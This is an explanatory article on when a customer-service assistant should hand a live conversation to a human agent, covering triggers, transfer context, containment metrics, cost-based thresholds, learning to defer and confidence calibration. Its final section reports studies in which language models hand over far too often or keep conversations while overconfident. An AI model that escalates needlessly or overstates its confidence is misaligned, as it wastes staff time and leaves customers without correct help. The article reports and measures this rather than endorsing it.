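# When a deployed assistant should hand a conversation to a human agent

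## What does it mean for an assistant to hand over a conversation?

Companies and public services increasingly use an AI system, the assistant, to answer people who contact them by text or voice. Human agents, who are employees or contractors, can take over conversations that the assistant cannot or should not finish. A handover happens when control of a live conversation passes from the assistant to a human agent. Product manuals and research papers also call it an escalation, a handoff or a transfer.

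The arrangement is older than AI. Researchers who study queues and staffing use "gatekeeper" for a first-stage server, human or machine, that tries to solve a request and may pass it to an expert. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model the gatekeeper's work as a series of attempts, each of which takes time and has some chance of solving the problem. After every failure, the gatekeeper has to choose between trying again and passing the customer on, so the question of handover recurs throughout a conversation.

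### A disputed refund

Suppose a customer returns a pair of boots she bought online for €140, and the shop refunds only €90. She tells the shop's chat assistant that her refund is €50 short. The assistant looks up the order, finds that the warehouse deducted €50 for worn soles, and explains this with a link to the returns policy. The customer replies that she never wore the boots outdoors and photographed them on the day she posted them.

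The assistant could now repeat the policy, ask for the photographs, or pay the €50 if the shop allows it to. It asks for the photographs. Once they arrive, it hands the conversation over and tells the customer that a colleague will join in about four minutes. The human agent reads the exchange, compares the photographs with the warehouse's note, and writes, "The marks in our record aren't on your boots. I'm refunding the other €50 now."

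A shop can have the assistant hand over whenever its estimated probability of being right falls below a threshold. A higher threshold means more handovers, and the right level depends on what errors and human time cost. The threshold is only useful if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it rates at 80 per cent should be right.

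Machine learning has separate terms for two versions of this decision. Abstention means declining to answer when unsure, whether or not someone else will answer instead. Learning to defer means training a system to decide, case by case, whether it or a particular human should answer, based on how good each is. The difference would matter to the customer with the boots, because however unsure the assistant is, a handover would help her very little if the human agent sees the same order record and can't overrule the warehouse.

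### How a handover starts

A customer can ask for a handover. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, gives the example of someone who types "talk to agent" mid-conversation. The software then redirects that person to an escalation routine, whatever the topic was. Whether a firm must honour such a request depends partly on the law.

The system can also start the handover, either because of a rule written in advance or because of something that happens in the chat. For example, the shop might decide that every disputed deduction needs a person, which Microsoft calls an explicit trigger. Microsoft calls the trigger implicit when the assistant cannot work out what the customer wants, and also when the customer asks for a person. A firm that wants to know how often its customers ask for a human agent should count those two cases separately.

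Finally, a human supervisor can step in without being asked by anyone in the conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping platform. Every chat the AI system handled had a designated human worker, who could watch it through an interface and take over on their own judgment. Because nobody can watch many chats closely, Alibaba also ran software that flagged chats at risk of failing. The paper distinguishes technical escalations, where the problem is beyond the system's ability, from emotional ones, where the customer has expressed frustration. In the boots case, photographs that the assistant cannot assess would be a technical reason to escalate, and an angry third message would be an emotional one. A supervisor who had noticed that the warehouse had been mislabelling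 returns all week might have stepped in before either.

Alibaba also sorted chats before they began and sent non-standard problems straight to human workers. This is routing rather than a handover, because the AI system never had control of those conversations.

### What the human agent receives

In a warm transfer, the customer is introduced to the expert along with the context of her problem, while in a cold transfer she has to start again. Customers prefer warm transfers, but Dada and colleagues note that these take more of a human gatekeeper's time, because the gatekeeper has to stay with the customer until an expert is free and cannot serve anyone else meanwhile. A cold transfer frees the gatekeeper at once but takes more of the expert's time, because the expert has to find out what the problem is.

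An assistant changes this trade-off because it can hold a practically unlimited number of conversations at once and loses nothing by waiting. Copilot Studio can send the human agent the full history of the conversation, along with the last topic, the customer's own phrases, her language and an optional private note. The customer may still get no introduction, so the transfer lies somewhere between warm and cold. Dada and colleagues treat transfers from chatbots as cold because, they say, chatbots typically can't make the more personal kind, but that classification is now too simple.

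A full transcript is also slow to read while a customer waits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a minimum package for an escalation, which for the boots might look like this:

- the original request, word for word: "My refund is €50 short"
- progress so far: the assistant explained the deduction, the customer rejected the explanation, and four photographs are attached
- the reason for the handover: she disputes a deduction, and only staff may decide those
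- the state to resume from: the order and the return record, already open
- a suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion: compare the photographs with the warehouse's note.

The last item is labeled because it is the assistant's guess, and a human agent in a hurry could easily mistake an unlabeled guess for a decision.

A handover should also include proof of the user's identity. At the US tax agency, the IRS, people reach a live chat with an employee through an automated chatbot. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, taxpayers used to be able to prove their identity later only if they had picked the right options in the chatbot. Otherwise, employees could answer only general questions, however well they understood the case. In March 2025, the IRS began testing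 a link that employees can send during the chat to verify a taxpayer's identity.

A human agent can receive the context of a conversation without taking it in. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looks at handover features from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce, which all pass on the history or a summary, and finds that none of them establishes that the recipient understood it. If the agent skims the notes and opens with "How can I help you today?", the customer has still had a cold transfer.

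### What is not a handover

An assistant that replies "I can't help with disputed deductions" has abstained without passing control to anyone. Adding a telephone number helps a little, but the customer still has to start again elsewhere. When the assistant asks a clarifying question, as it did with the photographs, it keeps control so that it can make progress. Such questions can prevent an unnecessary handover, but they can also delay one that the customer needed several messages ago.

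Opening a ticket brings in a human only after the live conversation has ended, so if that person misreads the ticket, the customer is not there to correct them. A promised callback has the same weakness. The US Social Security Administration offers callbacks to people who would otherwise wait on hold, and SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) reports that the agency cancels any that staff have not reached by the end of the day and does not carry them over to the next. Product labels don't show whether a feature transfers the live conversation. By default, the "Escalate" routine in Copilot Studio only shows a simple message to a user who asks for a person, and the firm can change that message into a link to a ticketing system. A live transfer requires a connection to the software that human agents use.

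A human can also be asked to approve a single action. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) uses a refund as an example. An AI system drafts a reply and proposes a credit above its limit, so it asks for human review. The reviewer rewords the reply, changes the amount and records why. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to approve it before another AI system makes the payment. People set and approved the amount without taking over the conversation. The shop could settle the boots case this way, with a human agent approving the €50 without the customer seeing while the assistant keeps talking to the customer.

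Shahid and colleagues want systems to record approval, abstention, escalation and handoff as separate events. They also require that a deliberate "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, a timeout or a failure. If the assistant stops replying after the photographs arrive, the shop needs to know whether it held back on purpose or crashed.

Firms need clear definitions before they can check handovers automatically. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) includes an escalation task in a benchmark for software that checks conversations against written policies. The software reads a multi-turn dialogue and returns true or false, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether a ticket counts as a handover.

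### The two errors

A handover is missed when the assistant keeps a conversation that a person should have had, and needless when the assistant passes on one it could have handled itself.

If the assistant keeps quoting the returns policy instead of handing the conversation over, and the customer gives up and leaves, she loses €50 and wastes an evening. The shop saves a few minutes of wages but may lose her as a customer or have to deal with a formal complaint. If she comes back the next day, a human agent has to handle a longer and angrier conversation than the one the assistant kept, while the people behind her in the queue wait.

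Now suppose she had only asked when the €90 would reach her account, and the assistant passed her on anyway. She waits four minutes for a date the assistant could have looked up, and the shop pays a human agent to read it out. Everyone else in the queue, including anyone with a real dispute, also waits longer without knowing that the assistant made an error.

Timing makes the two errors a matter of degree. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, mark every message in a dialogue as either normal or one at which the conversation should go to a human. An early handover may please the customer but uses up scarce staff, and a late one does the reverse. Their scoring rule therefore gives partial credit for a near miss. For a handover predicted *d* messages from the right place (negative if early, positive if late), the credit is approximately

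exp( −*d*² / (2*T*² (1 − λ·sgn *d*)) )

where *T* sets how much tolerance the rule allows, sgn *d* is +1 for a late handover and −1 for an early one, and λ, between −1 and 1, expresses whose costs matter more. With *T* = 1 and λ = 0, being one message out in either direction earns 0.61 instead of 1. With λ = 0.5, which favours the customer, one message early earns 0.72 and one message late only 0.37. The formula cannot supply λ. Somebody at the firm has to choose it, and in doing so decides how to weigh the customer's experience against the time of staff.

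A firm can also spot needless handovers more easily than missed ones. The human agent who receives a needless handover can report it, but a missed one may leave no record except a chat that ended.

### What the containment rate counts

Firms often judge an assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) notes that the rate directly affects how much a business saves through automation, which explains its appeal. Academic researchers have written much less about the rate, partly because most of their test systems have no human agents to escalate to.

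The boots conversation could end with the customer reading about the worn soles and accepting the deduction, or with her closing the window in disgust. Both endings count as contained. A shop that contains 70 of 100 conversations has a containment rate of 70 per cent whether it solved 65 of them or 25. It could raise that rate by making the button for a human agent harder to find.

USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021) objected that the Postal Service's automated telephone menus overstated their containment rate by counting callers who hung up before a transfer as contained, even when they had not got the help they needed. Excluding everyone who hangs up would not fix this, because many callers hang up once they hear where their parcel is. The inspectors asked for separate figures for completed and abandoned calls. They also pointed out that some transfers are a good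 sign, since sending a caller with a claim to the specialist office lowers the containment rate but makes the caller more likely to get an answer.

Other ways of counting blur the same distinction. IRS employees close each live chat with one of three codes. According to TIGTA, the code "resolved or deflected" covers both taxpayers whose questions they answered and those they sent to another part of the agency. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* argues that a measure must capture more than whether a caller reached an employee or a bot. Surveys can miss callers handled by automation. The Social Security Administration counts these callers as served, but it offers its post-call survey only to those who spoke to an employee and relies on a general form on its website for the rest.

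Repeat contact, where a customer comes back about the same problem within a set time, is closer to what a firm wants to know. Wang and colleagues set that time at seven days. The measure misses customers who have given up on the shop.

A firm can also have a person or a model read each conversation and classify its outcome. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) proposes seven end states, including full resolution, partial resolution and an unfinished conversation that the system handled well, and has the reader identify what prevented the customer's tasks from being completed. This is much more informative than containment, but the reader still has only the transcript. If the customer leaves straight after a polite explanation of the €50, the transcript ends the same way whether or not she accepted it.

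## How do the costs of errors and of human time set the threshold?

A firm can calculate when its assistant should hand over a conversation once it has put a price on a wrong answer and on a human agent's time. The rule that turns these two prices into a threshold fits on one line, and researchers have used versions of it since at least 1970. The rule needs changing when the human agent can also be wrong.

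### The basic rule

Suppose a US retailer estimates that a wrong answer from its assistant costs an average of c_w = $40, counting unnecessary refunds, repeat contacts and lost customers. A conversation with a human agent costs c_l = $8 in wages and overheads. For now, assume human agents are always right and a correct answer from the assistant costs nothing.

If the assistant is right with probability p, keeping the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $40. Handing it over costs $8 whatever happens. The handover is therefore cheaper when

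c_l < (1 − p) c_w

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The retailer's threshold is 1 − 8/40 = 0.8. When the assistant has an 80 per cent chance of being right, keeping the conversation costs $8 on average, the same as handing it to a person. The average cost of keeping it falls to $4 at 90 per cent and rises to $12 at 70 per cent, where the retailer does better to pay for the handover.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises the expected cost if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It rises to 0.9 if wrong answers cost twice as much, and falls to 0.6 if human time costs twice as much. When a human contact costs more than a wrong answer, the assistant should never hand over on these grounds.

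Correct answers also cost money, since the firm pays to run the assistant. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, lists costs for correct answers, wrong answers and rejections. If a correct answer costs c_c, a wrong answer c_w and a handoff c_l, the threshold becomes (c_w − c_l) / (c_w − c_c). At 50 cents per correct answer, the retailer's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.81, so leaving this cost out makes little difference here.

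### Chow's reject option

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that reads characters, for example, can reject a character when its confidence is low. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and how a system's error rate relates to its rejection rate. The machine should answer only when the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a rejection.

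Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate at each threshold. Suppose 1 per cent of the retailer's conversations have a confidence between 0.80 and 0.81. About one in five of those answers will be wrong, so raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 removes errors from about 0.2 per cent of all conversations. If the confidence figures are accurate, the retailer can estimate how many errors remain, without checking any answers, by adding up the expected errors in all the confidence bands from the threshold to 1.

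The assistant doesn't need an exact probability for every answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example in which abstaining is a fifth as bad as making an error. The system should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstain in between. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

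Handing a yes-or-no question to a human is only worthwhile if it costs less than half as much as an error, because a random guess is right half the time. Most customers' questions have more than two possible answers, so a guess is less likely to be right and it can be worth paying more for a human.

### When the human agent can be wrong

Now suppose that the retailer's human agents give a wrong answer in 10 per cent of the conversations they receive, and that their mistakes also cost $40. Call the human error rate h. A handover now costs c_l + h × c_w, or $8 + $4 = $12, and the assistant should hand over when

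p < 1 − h − c_l / c_w.

The threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

| Assistant's chance of being right | Keep | Hand over if humans are always right | Hand over if humans are wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| 0.75 | $10 | $8 | $12 |
| 0.65 | $14 | $8 | $12 |

If the retailer doesn't account for mistakes by its staff and leaves the threshold at 0.8, it pays $12 to avoid an expected cost of $10 whenever the assistant has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

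Under the formula, a handover is worthwhile only if the human agent's probability of being right exceeds the assistant's by more than c_l / c_w, which is 20 percentage points here. In the boots dispute, a human agent with no more information or authority than the assistant would fall short of that margin.

### What miscalibration costs

Suppose the assistant overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points in every conversation. When its real chance is 60 per cent, it reports 70 per cent, which just meets the threshold, so it keeps the conversation. This costs the retailer $16 on average, $4 more than the $12 cost of a handover. The loss falls to $2 when the real chance is 65 per cent and to zero when it is 70 per cent.

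DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result that a constant bias of μ shifts the threshold the assistant applies from its best value, τ*, to τ* − μ, and that the expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. An assistant that understates its chances by 0.1 hands over conversations it has as much as an 80 per cent chance of getting right. At 80 per cent, a handover costs $12 and keeping the conversation would have cost $8, so the retailer again loses $4.

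A larger bias affects more conversations and costs more in each one. If conversations are spread evenly across the probability scale, a bias of 0.1 costs the retailer an average of 20 cents per conversation, and a bias of 0.2 costs 80 cents. Over 100,000 conversations, the totals are $20,000 and $80,000.

If the assistant is always overconfident by 0.1, the retailer can measure that bias and correct it by raising the threshold on the reported figure from 0.7 to 0.8. A bias that varies is harder to correct. If the assistant is overconfident by 0.1 about refunds and underconfident by 0.1 about deliveries, its average confidence may look perfect while it keeps too many refund disputes and passes on too many delivery questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found offsetting errors like these in one of the language models they tested.

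*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The retailer could set one for refunds and another for deliveries. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, setting separate thresholds takes more data than setting one, and the alternative is to recalibrate the confidence figures so that a single threshold works for every class. The retailer could also skip the formula, try several thresholds on past conversations whose outcomes it knows, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This method only requires the confidence figures to rank the conversations in roughly the right order.

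### Why deferring differs from abstaining

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. That suits a system that sets cases aside without regard to what happens next, but in a handover a particular person has to answer, and people are better at some questions than at others.

Suppose the assistant has a 65 per cent chance of being right about a billing question and the same chance with a technical fault. The retailer's human agents get 5 per cent of billing questions and 40 per cent of technical ones wrong. Keeping either conversation has an expected cost of $14, while handing it over has an expected cost of $10 for the billing question and $24 for the technical fault. The assistant should therefore hand over the billing question and keep the technical one, but an abstention rule with one threshold would treat them alike because the assistant is equally unsure of both.

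*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer to address this problem. In its example, a system detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor who would take the case is even worse at recognising them, the system should make the prediction itself despite its uncertainty. The paper also proves that abstention is a special case of learning to defer, in which the human's expected loss is the same for every input.

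### How a system learns to defer

Training starts with a joint loss, a single score for the assistant and the human agent together. Let s be 1 if the assistant hands over and 0 if it keeps the conversation. Ignoring the cost of human time, the loss in one conversation is

(1 − s) × [assistant is wrong] + s × [human agent is wrong]

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The loss ignores the assistant's mistakes in conversations it hands over, because the customer never sees them. An assistant trained this way can afford to be bad at questions that human agents answer well.

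A computer can't easily minimise this loss. Training normally works by making small changes to a model and following the slope of the loss downwards, but a count of errors stays flat until an answer flips from wrong to right, and then jumps. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smoother function that should lead to the same decisions.

Madras and colleagues replaced the count of errors with a measure of how much probability the model gave the right answer, and had the model output a probability of deferring instead of a yes or no. They tested the method with simulated decision-makers. In one test, they flipped 30 per cent of the simulated human's predictions for one group of people, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of model and human still beat either alone, because the system learned to defer more often on the group where the human was reliable.

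Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that minimising a surrogate of this kind does not always produce the best decisions when there are several possible answers, even with unlimited data. In their image test, a system trained this way learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images fell to zero while the human's stayed the same, so having the model handle every image looked better than deferring.

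They proposed treating "hand over" as one more possible answer. The model divides its probability among all the ordinary answers and this extra one, and the loss for one training example is

−log q(right answer) − [human agent was right] × log q(hand over)

where q is the share of probability that the model gives each option. When the human agent was wrong, the model can lower the loss only by putting more probability on the right answer. When the human agent was right, putting probability on a handover also lowers it.

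Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it gives the same decisions as minimising the joint loss. Suppose the assistant's best answer is right 75 per cent of the time and the human agent's answer 90 per cent. Training moves the shares towards 0.75/1.9 = 0.39 for the assistant's answer and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for a handover. The assistant hands over because that option has the larger share.

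The retailer would not want that result, because it ignores the $8. Mozannar and Sontag also give a version of the loss for unequal costs, which weights each option by how much cheaper it was than the most expensive one. For the retailer, the weights would be:

- where the human agent was right: 40 for the right answer, 32 for a handover and 0 for a wrong answer
- where the human agent was wrong: 48 for the right answer, 0 for a handover and 8 for a wrong answer.

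Averaged over conversations like this one, the assistant's best answer gets a weight of 30.8 and a handover gets 28.8. The assistant keeps the conversation, as it should with a threshold of 0.7.

### Is joint training worth the trouble?

A simpler method is to train the assistant as usual, estimate separately how often the human agent would be right, and compare that with how often the assistant would be. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this also leads to the best decisions in theory. Its weakness is that some of the training goes to questions the assistant will end up handing over, which matters most when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images, their joint method reached 70.1 per cent accuracy and the separate method 62.3 per cent. In a test on hateful and offensive tweets, the two did about equally well.

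A more accurate system can also be more expensive. In another of their image tests, the joint method was 96.3 per cent accurate and the separate method 95.1 per cent, but the joint method sent 48 per cent of the images to the human and the separate method only 21 per cent. The training had not accounted for the cost of human time. At the retailer's prices, the joint method would cost about $5.35 per case and the separate method about $3.61.

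Combining a model with a human can also increase unfairness. In the tweet test, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated human who was equally accurate on both kinds. When they combined the two with the separate method, the gap rose to 0.449. A firm should therefore check how errors are distributed across customer groups after handovers, instead of checking the assistant and the staff separately.

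Many firms rent a language model they can't retrain. They can only learn the handover decision and must accept the model's answers as they are, so the separate method is the realistic choice for them.

### The records a firm needs

Both methods need records of past cases that contain the customer's request, the right answer and the human agent's answer. Training only uses whether the human was right, so the firm doesn't have to model the exact reply. Madras and colleagues suggest that decisions from many people can substitute for those of one person, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

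Human answers may exist for only some of the cases. In the image test where the joint method reached 96.3 per cent, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images and only the correct labels for another 50,000. They trained a second model to predict when the human would be wrong and used its predictions in place of the missing human answers.

In customer service, a firm usually learns the right answer only when a person looks at the conversation. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that gets feedback only on the questions it defers. If the system overestimates the model's accuracy on one kind of question early on, it stops deferring those questions and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate until enough human reviews have come in. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning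 to Defer in Content Moderation*, address the same problem by sending some posts to reviewers mainly to get a label, but they allow only one such post in the queue at a time so that reviewers can continue their other work.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert's answer is always correct. A retailer can't assume this about its staff. If it records their answers as correct by default, it will estimate h as zero, so it needs another check, such as a second reviewer or tracking repeat contacts.

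### Choosing between several human agents

When several people could take the conversation, the firm should work out the expected cost of handing over to each of them, including errors, and compare the lowest with the expected cost of keeping the conversation. Suppose a front-line agent costs $8 and gets 30 per cent of tax questions wrong, a specialist costs $14 and gets 2 per cent wrong, and each error costs $40. The expected cost of a handover is then $20 for the front-line agent and $14.80 for the specialist. The assistant should hand over to the specialist when its own chance of being right is below 1 − 14.80/40 = 0.63.

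Training such a system is harder than the rule suggests. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a "hand over" option for each person and a reward for everyone who was right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that if six of eight experts are right about an example, it counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Examples that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the choice hardly matters. A later method rewards only one correct expert per example, but this lowers the scores of the others who were right, and the system can stop choosing a specialist in a rare subject.

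Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately from the model's own answer. In their tests, this was the only method that stayed stable as they added experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes another problem with the earlier losses for several experts. Training on them might not find a perfect solution even if the kind of model in use could make every decision perfectly. Few firms have enough records of each employee's work to use these methods, so one error rate per team and topic is a more practical place to start.

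### Where the assumptions fail

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that they assume costs are known and fixed. The retailer's $40 cost per error is an average over very different mistakes. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $5, an $8 human contact is never worth it. If wrongly closing an account costs $400, the threshold rises to 0.88. It can't rise above 0.9 however expensive the error is, because beyond that point the assistant is more likely to be right than the human agent. That limit is higher if human mistakes cost less than the assistant's, for example because agents notice and correct some of them before the customer leaves.

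*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the cost of a rejection is hard to state in some applications and describes an alternative, in which the firm chooses an acceptable error rate for the answers the assistant still gives. The firm can instead limit the share of conversations it hands over. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that, for yes-or-no problems, the best rule under such a limit is also the best rule for some fixed cost of abstaining, so a limit on handovers implies a cost for each one. If limited staffing forces the retailer's threshold down to 0.5, the retailer is acting as if a human contact cost $16, and it could check whether hiring would be cheaper.

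The basic rule assumes that one case doesn't affect another, so it leaves out the value of what a firm learns from a handover. Suppose 500 customers ask about a new returns policy, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant has misread it. Judged separately, each conversation is worth keeping with the assistant, at an expected cost of $4. But the assistant will be right with all 500 customers or wrong with all of them, and a single early handover could reveal the mistake before it costs the firm $20,000.

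Human error rates also change from one case to the next. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy mammograms early in the morning and 71.7 per cent late in the morning. If the error rate of the retailer's agents rose from 10 to 20 per cent during a shift, the threshold should fall from 0.7 to 0.6. Mou and colleagues trained systems to follow such changes, which improved accuracy on an image task by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The experts were simulated from real annotators, and the method hasn't been tested with people at work. Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

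A threshold that ignores delays to later customers assumes that a human agent is always free. The model of Saketos and colleagues includes those delays in the cost of a handover. If the delay from a handover is valued at $4, the retailer's threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

The threshold applies to a single decision, but in a live chat the assistant can ask a question before deciding. Suppose it has a 65 per cent chance of being right, and asking for a photograph would inconvenience the customer by an amount valued at $1. The photograph is equally likely to raise that chance to 95 per cent or lower it to 35 per cent. Asking first and then applying the threshold costs $8 on average, while an immediate handover costs $12.

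## Can a language model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

To set a handover threshold, a firm needs an estimate of how likely the assistant is to be right, and a language model doesn't give one unless asked. Firms can get an estimate in several ways, all of which catch some errors but tend to miss the ones a model makes confidently. When researchers let the model decide whether to hand over, the results differ greatly between models, and some of the newest hand over too often rather than too rarely.

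### Ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the model's supplier discloses these probabilities, a firm can average them over an answer with almost no extra computation. However, they partly measure uncertainty about wording, because "Your refund will arrive on Friday" and "You'll have the money by Friday" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. A model that has misread the returns policy may also give a probability near 100% to every word of a wrong answer.

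For this reason, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats token probabilities only as raw evidence. The firm has to collect past answers, mark them right or wrong, and fit a formula that converts token probabilities into the chance that an answer is right.

The firm can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This works with any rented model and takes one short extra request. Shaikh notes that earlier research found such self-assessments informative but imperfectly calibrated.

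Another method is to ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If seven out of ten answers say a refund is due on Friday, two say Monday and one says no refund is due, agreement is 70 per cent. Grouping by meaning prevents differences in wording from counting as disagreement, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. If the model misreads the policy in the same way every time, all ten will agree on the wrong answer.

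A verifier is a separate model that scores the finished answer before the customer sees it. It helps most when it can check something the assistant didn't, such as the order record. If it sees only the same documents as the assistant, it may well misread them in the same way.

Shaikh's own method updates the confidence estimate while the model is writing, so the model can stop partway through an answer. In a test on coding problems, a small model that did this got better results for the same cost than one that finished each answer first, though it passed the work to a larger model rather than a person. Shaikh also proves that errors in the confidence estimate limit how well any such system can perform, and concludes that firms gain more from better calibration than from a more sophisticated handover rule.

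Conformal methods take any of these scores and set a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Suppose the retailer from the cost example wants the assistant to keep and get wrong at most 2 per cent of all conversations. It takes *n* past conversations in which it knows whether the assistant was right, and picks the lowest threshold at which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.02

where *k* is the number of those conversations that the assistant would have kept and got wrong. With 999 past conversations, *k* can be at most 19. The chance that the assistant keeps the next conversation and gets it wrong is then no more than 2 per cent, however poor the confidence scores are. Poor scores just mean that more conversations go to people.

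The guarantee holds only if new conversations come from the same mix as the old ones, so a new returns policy or a courier strike can break it. It is also an average, so the assistant could be wrong far more often about refunds if it were wrong less often about deliveries. The 2 per cent is a share of all conversations. If the assistant keeps only half of them, up to 4 per cent of its answers may be wrong.

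### Why calibration is not enough

An assistant that reports 80 per cent confidence in every conversation and is right in 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would never hand over. The retailer also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when the assistant is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. On this measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

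In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which another language model plays the customer, and general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark. After each task, they rated their own confidence. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

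The airline scores are still modest. Princeton HAL's leaderboard of 13 AI agents on these tasks shows discrimination ranging from 0.42 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 0.75 for GPT-5.2 (xhigh) (Princeton HAL, *Benchmark*, *Claude 3.5 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* pages). One agent completed 81 per cent of its tasks but scored only 0.52 for discrimination, so its confidence would have been almost useless for choosing which conversations to hand over. These figures are rough, because there are only 26 tasks and the most accurate agent failed just 17 per cent of its runs.

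The timing is a problem too. The models gave these ratings when the task was over, and a live handover has to happen earlier.

### When the model makes the decision

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models behave when they decide for themselves whether to hand over. They used eight models from four families and five large sets of recorded human decisions:

- whether hotel guests kept or cancelled a booking
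- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment to be toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated higher
- whom people wanted a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and predicted the human decision. It usually also got a signal of how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, such as the fact that 91 per cent of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loan. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human. Most conditions had 250 cases.

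Every model handed over less often as its accuracy rose, but from very different starting points. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which the model handed over half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. This analysis excludes the car crashes, where the models handed over at least 68 per cent of cases with or without a signal.

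| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100 per cent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would hand over most decisions even if it were certain to get them right.

The retailer's best threshold was 70 per cent once it allowed for staff mistakes. GPT-5-mini would tend to keep a conversation with a 60 per cent chance of success, even though the retailer should hand it over. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, would tend to hand over one with an 85 per cent chance, costing the retailer $12 instead of $6. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

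To measure the models' implicit estimates of their own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal. If a model then handed over as often as it had when its accuracy was 90 per cent, they took its estimate to be 90 per cent. On this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their average accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent. The method assumes that removing the signal changes nothing else about how a model decides, so the exact gaps are less certain than the general pattern.

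GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy, 80 per cent, was close to the actual 78 per cent because its errors offset each other. It underrated itself by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overrated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model and one of the quickest to hand over. A model's confidence and its threshold for handing over do not predict each other, so a firm has to measure them separately.

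### Teaching a model the threshold

The researchers then told two of the models: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." The right threshold at that ratio is 75 per cent. They also gave the models more room to reason before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and handing over.

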